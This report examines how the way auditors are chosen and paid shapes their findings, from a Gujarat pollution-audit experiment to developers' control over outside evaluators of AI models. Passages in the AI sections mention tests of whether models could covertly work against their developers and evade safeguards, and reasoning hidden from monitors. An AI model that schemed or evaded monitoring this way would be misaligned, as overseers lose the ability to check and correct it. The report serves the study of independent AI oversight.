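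The low prices of audits suggest that many auditors skipped the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000. The board thought the audits too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, on the grounds that the board wasn't following up on them.

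### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery placed just under half of them in a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.

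In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The accuracy score averaged the differences between audits and back-checks across pollutants, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score well.

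Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system. The auditors there had no warning, so these visits show how they reported when they didn't expect anyone to check.

### How far the reports were from the truth

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

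The back-checks did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the bunching came from plants aiming to only just comply, or from the government setting the limit to suit them. Auditors also reported some plants as far dirtier than the back-checks found them, presumably because inventing a barely compliant reading was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, and the ordinary auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. Some of that gap may not be due to dishonesty, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and back-checkers didn't, so plants could have run their filters harder on audit days. But advance notice doesn't explain the bunching or the fees too low to pay for the tests. Auditors in the new system also booked their visits, yet their reports were much more accurate.

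False reports of compliance were about 80% less common in the new system, but auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Many audit firms worked in both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

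### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. The legal limit was 30, and back-check readings at those plants averaged 191.

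The reduction came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, under 10% were.

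A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group also affect the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine because the same plants had records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

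### Why the experiment can't say which change worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy. Testing each change separately would have needed many more plants.

The parts probably also depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, despite the back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, a randomly assigned auditor could invent them and keep the fee, or take a bribe from the plant. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even an honest auditor would struggle to do it.

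Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy mattered. When this pay began, the pollution reported by auditors in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system, after falling through the first year. The pay may not explain the whole jump, because the researchers had also just shown auditors how the accuracy formula applied to their first-year readings, and 27 audit firms took part in the second year, compared with 18 in the first.

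The evidence that back-checks had their own effect is more tentative. Late in the experiment, audit firms in the ordinary system reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check. Higher income alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because firms that worked in both systems reported differently in each, even though they had the extra money in both.

### Fixed prices when the customer still chooses

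New York State controls the price of vehicle inspections but lets motorists choose among private stations, most of which also do repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competition had an especially strong effect on new stations, which had few loyal customers. Each extra competitor made less difference than the last, but the effect continued up to the sixth.

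A lenient station can't charge more for the test, but it may keep a customer whose repairs are worth thousands of dollars. A fixed fee therefore doesn't prevent leniency if customers can go elsewhere and the inspector sells something else. Motorists also gain nothing from a strict test, unlike the insurers that sought out S&P's stricter ratings.

Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates and didn't retest the cars, so places with many stations might have had cleaner cars. But competition had a larger effect on cars built before 1996, whose results were easier to manipulate because a mechanic could run the tailpipe test on a cleaner car instead. That substitution requires the inspector's help. Volkswagen didn't need such help because its cars had devices that detected when a test was under way, as described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach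 Us about Why Companies Cheat*.

### Which factory inspectors are strict

Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Audits of factory working conditions are nearly an exception, because the brands that buy a factory's goods often pay for them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations, on matters such as child labour, working hours and blocked fire exits. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results below.

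| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The team is all women, rather than all men | 6% more |
| The team includes men and women, rather than only men | 7% more |

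The effect of payment is small compared with the misreporting in Gujarat, perhaps because these factories had less control. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and the result held without the audits in which the factory might have chosen the auditor. Factories that pay for an audit but don't choose the auditor may get only slightly more lenient treatment, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things.

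Teams with longer experience at the auditing company reported more violations, but each extra year added less than the one before. Graduate degrees and unannounced visits made no clear difference. One possible reason for the differences between male and female auditors is that most factory workers were women, and auditors said these workers spoke more openly to other women. Auditing companies mostly assigned staff by language and availability, and none of the managers interviewed said they considered gender.

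A longer list of violations isn't necessarily more accurate. Nobody reinspected the factories to check, and a strict team might cite faults that don't matter. Leniency is a more plausible explanation for the differences linked to payment and familiarity, since neither should change what is wrong with a factory.

Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises a wider review by Short and Toffel. The review also found that inspectors were more lenient when they had long relationships with a firm or could sell it other services. The finding about other services fits New York's repair shops better than it fits the mixed evidence on accountants' consulting fees.

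### A seal that attracted less trustworthy sites

An assessment can also mislead if less trustworthy firms are more likely to apply for it. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained after he controlled for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

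A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than one that visitors already trust. TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's study, saying that it turned away 12% of applicants and required every successful applicant to change something first. Both could be true, because a certifier can reject many bad applicants and still leave the seal more common among untrustworthy sites than among others. Edelman's figures imply that untrustworthy sites held the seal at about 2.2 times the rate of others. If TRUSTe had rejected half of the untrustworthy applicants and nobody else, untrustworthy sites would have had to apply at more than four times the rate of others to produce that result.

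Edelman used SiteAdvisor, a website-rating service, to judge which sites were trustworthy, and disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. TRUSTe's seal and SiteAdvisor's ratings may also have covered different problems. TRUSTe's standards concerned the use of personal information, and Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* cites a complaint that TRUSTe did not handle cases involving software. If so, a site could push intrusive downloads on visitors without breaking the rules for its seal.

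### Certified breast implants with the wrong silicone

In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk medical device appoints a certifier, known as a notified body, to check the device before sale. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP secretly used cheap industrial-grade silicone in its implants. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that a court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud in 2013.

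TÜV had to examine the implants' design and PIP's quality-control system, but not test whether the finished implants contained the declared silicone. According to Brick Court Chambers, a German patient, Mrs Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong material if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply with the rules.

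French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV did enough. A court in Toulon ordered it to compensate the women, an appeal court reversed the order, and the supreme civil court then overturned the reversal (Jones Day, 2019). In 2021 an appeal court in Versailles found that TÜV had not breached its duties, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*. The criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud.

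A certifier could follow the European rules carefully without ever opening an implant, so none of this shows that PIP's fees made TÜV lenient. The manufacturer's power to choose could still matter, because a manufacturer with something to hide has no reason to pick a certifier that does more than the rules require. An unannounced test of gel from finished implants might have caught the fraud, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

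### What direct measurement adds to the evidence from finance

The dispute over S&P's switch to issuer fees is hard to settle, partly because no one can look up a bond's correct rating. In Gujarat, a second pollution reading showed what the auditor should have reported. A lottery also decided which plants entered the new audit system, while where Fitch grew was not random.

Similar reforms might achieve less in finance. Gujarat's audits often cost less than the measurements they were supposed to contain, so there was a great deal to improve. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few auditors, but they note that it hasn't reliably kept American auditors and rating agencies accurate without oversight. Their experiment was also too short to show whether the back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

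## Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators

Gujarat's new audit system assigned auditors to plants by lottery, paid them from a central fund, and required plants to accept both arrangements. AI developers still choose most of the outside evaluators who examine their unreleased models, pay some of them, and decide how much each one can see.

### Who pays

OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline. The payment can be money, free or subsidised use of OpenAI's models, or both, and it never depends on what the assessor finds. By contrast, the agencies that rated mortgage securities earned most of their fee only if the bank accepted the rating. But even an assessor whose fee is guaranteed can hope for another contract. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published make the agreement's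 terms confidential, so anyone relying on an assessment can't easily find out how much the assessor earns from OpenAI.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI agents, takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Donations from foundations and individuals provide most of its funding, and it lists the UK government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and, according to METR's *Why donate?*, no donations from employees of the leading developers. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant assessment.

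METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (CNBC, 2026). In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years, but METR doesn't need developers' fees to survive.

METR uses a lot of free computing. Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models. A theft gives some idea of the scale. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had spent three weeks using up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice, partly because its own experiments use so many tokens. The stolen credits alone were worth about 4% of what METR raised in 2024.

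Anthropic pays at least one assessor directly. In September 2026 it announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it would fund this work because it was urgent, but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. Anthropic's fees are probably a small share of Accenture's income, but the people who work on the account may depend on them more than the firm does, as with Enron and Arthur Andersen.

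It is less clear who pays the others. Apollo Research and Transluce, which study unwanted behaviour in AI models, and the security firm Irregular have agreed to work with OpenAI. They presumably received its standard offer of payment, but OpenAI's statement doesn't name the assessors that accept. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, is a for-profit company that announced $40 million of new funding in August. Its investors will eventually want revenue, and its independence will depend partly on whether that comes from the developers whose models it tests or from the businesses that use those models.

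### How an unpaid assessor can depend on a developer

Moody's and S&P could rate a public bond even if the issuer refused to pay, but an AI assessor can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that working with such models and receiving free computing give it a reason to keep relations with AI companies "cordial".

If a developer withdrew METR's access to its systems, METR might also lose donations, because donors presumably support it partly for its ability to examine systems that few other outsiders see. This access used to be informal. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had piloted tests with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangement guaranteeing access.

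Some experiments are hard to do without the developer's help, even when an assessor has the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure for this, so OpenAI asked outsiders, including METR, to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments and explained why it rejected some of their recommendations. The review seems to have been useful, but it relied on evidence that OpenAI had produced.

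Developers also control the timetable. OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to examine OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, before release. It got four. The AEF-1 standard, which several assessors have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that assessors often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A short test favours the developer even if the assessor is strict, because the assessor can report only what it had time to find.

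Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that assessors accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Publicly funded evaluators still depend on developers for access to their systems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute don't need fees from developers, but they test OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements, as described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and built an attack on it that worked about half the time. OpenAI publicised this as a success of the partnership. However, a developer can more easily welcome a flaw that its engineers can fix than a conclusion that it shouldn't release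 a model, so the case provides little evidence of how OpenAI would treat an assessor that reached such a conclusion.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same on September 12, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's AI blog, thezvi. On September 29 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a much weaker commitment than Amodei's and Altman's because an evaluator can be independent without employee-level access. CNBC noted that the pledges left open who would fund the evaluators and how much the evaluators would see.

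Anthropic was the first to give METR "employee-like access". It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had started work with this access. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk.

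METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). The first two exclusions are unlikely to matter much to a risk assessment. Architecture matters more, because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes its behaviour harder to monitor. Developers have good commercial reasons to protect their designs, but an assessor that can't see them has to judge this danger indirectly.

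Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for its assessors, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, where assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's position has apparently changed. In September, NPR described Accenture's evaluators as having employee-like access, but by mid-October Anthropic was describing every partnership except METR's as early and more limited.

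Anthropic also decides who qualifies as an evaluator. It wrote the criteria, applies them and assigns each assessor to a tier. The criteria are sensible. They include expertise and independence, and an evaluator should not hold equity in the company. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review. Starting with limited access is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but the prospect of more access also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic during the review, even if Anthropic doesn't intend this.

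Anthropic compared its arrangement to the way regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but not their selection or removal, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

Google signed the Accord and had already taken part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents used inside AI companies might act without permission. It is not clear whether Google has agreed to embed an outside evaluator.

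### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Before OpenAI settled its own terms with assessors, it fired three safety researchers who had worked with outsiders or argued for more outside scrutiny. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni was working on an industry-wide commitment to keep AI systems monitorable. Jasmine Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development. OpenAI dismissed them on October 1, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

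The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the leak's source, and Balesni says its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspect. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and METR had hired him as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. He denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

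Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says that OpenAI objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal about monitoring with Greenblatt, but says that he had removed company secrets and was allowed to talk to Greenblatt. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and says that she opened a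 sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it fired them. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

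OpenAI hasn't published what it found, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may reasonably fire someone who gives away the design of a leading model, but the dismissals could weaken outside assessment even if they were justified. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. An assessor needs employees to volunteer what isn't in the documents, and they are less likely to if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, because it could show which one an employee had broken.

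### What OpenAI agreed in November

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the agreements would give the four organisations "deep access" to internal models and systems and would support its commitments under the White House Accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table shows the first phase. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for the behaviour its developer wants.

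| Assessor | What it examines | Duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
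| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Unclear | Internal models and systems, using Goodfire's own software |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave. The two have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on the test's scope.

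Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Accountants require assurance to serve someone other than the party being assessed, so only the published findings would qualify. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners could still become rich by agreeing to sell later.

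In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account that draws on NPR's reporting, describes a list of approved employees and reports that assessors must involve OpenAI's management before having a substantive conversation with anyone else.

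Critics object that none of this amounts to the employee-level access Altman pledged. Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that the projects are short and that assessors can't read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he asked colleagues why the company was still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised employee-level access, and that nobody had a good answer. Korbak complains that OpenAI is treating auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks.

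The lack of access to Slack could matter a great deal. The rating agencies' internal emails contained doubts about mortgage ratings that did not appear in their published methods and grades. An assessor that can read only the documents it requests, and talk freely only to approved employees, could easily miss similar doubts inside OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. This reply is partly fair. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of tests without reading the whole company's messages, and four assessors with different methods may find problems that one would miss. Nathan Calvin, who called METR's scope extremely narrow, also thought the projects were a reasonable first step. But the lack of a standard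 doesn't explain why the access fell so far short of Altman's pledge, since Anthropic had no standard to follow either and had given METR much broader access a month earlier.

### Whether developers drop strict assessors

The case for catering would be much stronger if a developer had dropped an assessor for being too strict, but it is not clear that this has ever happened. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, warned that evaluators who rely on big developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping". Neither gave an example of these things happening.

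METR's experience is some evidence against the worry. In August it published a report on the Hugging Face breach that was very damaging to OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal says the report laid the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. Within three months METR had a new agreement with OpenAI and much deeper access at Anthropic.

However, OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to keep METR. Altman had made a public pledge, the company had signed the White House Accord, and around the time it announced the new agreements, California sued it over the breach and other incidents. Dropping the best-known assessor then would have looked terrible. An assessor that published something equally harsh in a quieter year, about a problem nobody had heard of, might be dropped.

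A developer can also punish an assessor without ending the relationship, much as Enron could have cut Andersen's consulting work while keeping it as auditor. The developer could offer fewer days, a narrower question or an older version of the model. OpenAI did give METR a narrower scope than METR had asked for, but OpenAI was already worried about protecting its intellectual property before METR's report came out, so the report may not have influenced the decision.

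Even when a developer has clearly dropped an assessor, it may have done so for reasons other than the assessor's strictness. ITPro has linked misconfigurations at Irregular to AI incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of those companies stopped using Irregular, the misconfigurations might be the reason. To show that strictness was the reason, researchers would need to know what the assessor had found, how its contract terms changed, and whether more lenient assessors kept their terms. Confidential contracts make most of that hard to learn.

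## Selective release of commissioned evaluations

A developer that dislikes an assessor's findings doesn't have to drop the assessor if it can keep the report private.

### Shadow ratings

Bond issuers can keep an unwelcome grade private by first asking a rating agency for a shadow rating, a confidential preliminary view of the grade a bond would get. The agency publishes a rating only if the issuer goes ahead. An issuer that dislikes the grade can go to another agency, as the banks did with mortgage securities. It can also change the terms of the bond or borrow from a bank instead.

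Companies often have legitimate reasons to ask a rating agency for an unpublished opinion. A company considering a takeover may want to know how much it can borrow without losing its current rating, and publishing the answer would reveal the plan. S&P and Moody's both sell this kind of advice. The practice becomes a problem when issuers use it to decide which opinions investors see.

"Shadow rating" also has meanings that don't involve hiding a bad result. Banks use the term for their own models' estimates of the grades agencies would give to unrated borrowers. For an insured bond, it can mean the grade the bond would have without the insurer's guarantee.

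### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why hiding a bad result might not work. Suppose every developer has commissioned one test, customers know this, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody published, customers would value each system at the average score of 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then publish. Customers would assume that the remaining developers averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until every developer except the worst had a reason to publish, and customers could assume that any developer that didn't publish had the lowest score.

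The argument holds only if scores can't be faked, publishing them costs nothing, and customers know that a score exists and draw conclusions when it is withheld. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if customers don't know whether a score exists, because a developer with a bad score can then pass for one that never had its model tested.

Suppose only half of the developers in the example have a score, and customers can't tell which half. Developers will then hide any score below about 41, because customers value a silent developer's system at about 41, the true average for the silent group. If nine in ten have a score, the cut-off falls to 24. Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of secret rating purchases relies on the same uncertainty.

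A simple example with pass-or-fail tests shows how much information readers lose when a developer publishes results selectively. In this example, a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. A safe system passes each test 90% of the time, an unsafe one passes 30% of the time, and the results of repeated tests are independent. The developer tests in secret, stops at the first pass, and publishes only that result.

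| What the relying party knows | Chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| It passed a single test announced in advance | 75% |
| It passed at least one of up to three secret attempts | 60% |
| It failed twice and then passed | 6% |
| The developer is silent about a test that certainly took place | 12.5% |
| The developer is silent, and there was an even chance that it ran one test | 39% |

If safe and unsafe systems are equally common, and a safe one passes an evaluation 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30%, then a system that passes its only evaluation has a 75% chance of being safe (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). With three attempts, a safe system gets at least one pass 99.9% of the time and an unsafe one 65.7%, so the chance that a system with a published pass is safe falls to 60%. A reader who doesn't know about the secret attempts will still believe 75%, and will be even further off if the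 developer is hiding two failures. Real tests of the same system tend to agree, so repeated attempts would usually help an unsafe system less than this.

### Who can stop a report from coming out

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. Under one of them, an assessor may use its work for research and academic publication, but must first submit anything it wants to publish and get OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI said it reviews these reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't restrict OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval.

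The definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and it treats versions and snapshots of a model separately. An assessor that finds something alarming in an early version may therefore have to keep it confidential even after the finished model is released. Another excerpt generally lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would probably be obsolete.

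OpenAI described its practice more fully in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Assessors could publish freely about tests they ran independently after a model's release, but needed approval to publish results from before it. OpenAI sometimes printed excerpts from an assessor's report in its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, and sometimes wrote its own summary. It showed assessors these summaries in advance but had "the final say" over the card's content. Another developer said in the survey that it preferred not to name its outside evaluators. Readers who don't know who tested a model can't tell when a tester has published nothing.

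METR's notes give some idea of how OpenAI has used these powers. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, it made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR (2025) disclosed that it made one material edit to its account of the review at OpenAI's request. It removed a mention of differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. The deleted passage concerned whether OpenAI had followed one of METR's most urgent recommendations, which was to set out clear criteria for calling a model dangerous.

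Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in its GPT-5 report as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and some background on an interim report. He said none of them affected the report's conclusions or tone.

METR was more open about the limits of this arrangement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it again did not change its conclusions. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

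This record is reassuring but limited. It comes from one assessor that takes no fee for this work, and it covers only published reports. Comparing the text before and after review also can't show whether METR wrote the draft more cautiously because it knew that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff would read it.

A developer can also be selective about the evidence it gives an assessor. In evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on several unverified assurances from OpenAI, including one that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. Such an assurance is weaker than seeing the evidence but still useful, because OpenAI could not have held back a contradictory result without making a false statement.

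### The terms of November 2026

Apollo Research got better publication terms for its four-month project inside OpenAI. It will publish two reports, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations. According to terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the project.

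In Dye's terms, these rights let readers know that something is missing. A reader who learns that OpenAI removed the main evidence for a reassuring conclusion can trust that conclusion less. However, OpenAI could still cite confidentiality to justify a redaction it made for a less favourable reason, because almost anything about an unreleased model is confidential. Apollo would have to judge whether the stated reason was the real one.

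Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. It can do so only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a fair chance to keep rumours out of the findings. But if an engineer privately doubts a safety test, as some rating analysts doubted mortgage ratings, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

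Transluce's terms are stricter in one respect. Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. At least one of the models it will examine is internal. Readers can't infer anything from its silence about that model, because Transluce can't publish the results whether they are good or bad.

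OpenAI can't hide those results completely, though, because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions to the committee. These provisions help if the committee is willing to act on bad news. Transluce will also report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Delaying the release of a finding can also greatly reduce its effect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 would give a developer time to fix problems before an assessor reveals them. Security researchers do the same with software flaws because publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. A conclusion that a developer's oversight is inadequate doesn't help attackers in the same way, and customers may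 need it while deciding whether to use the model.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

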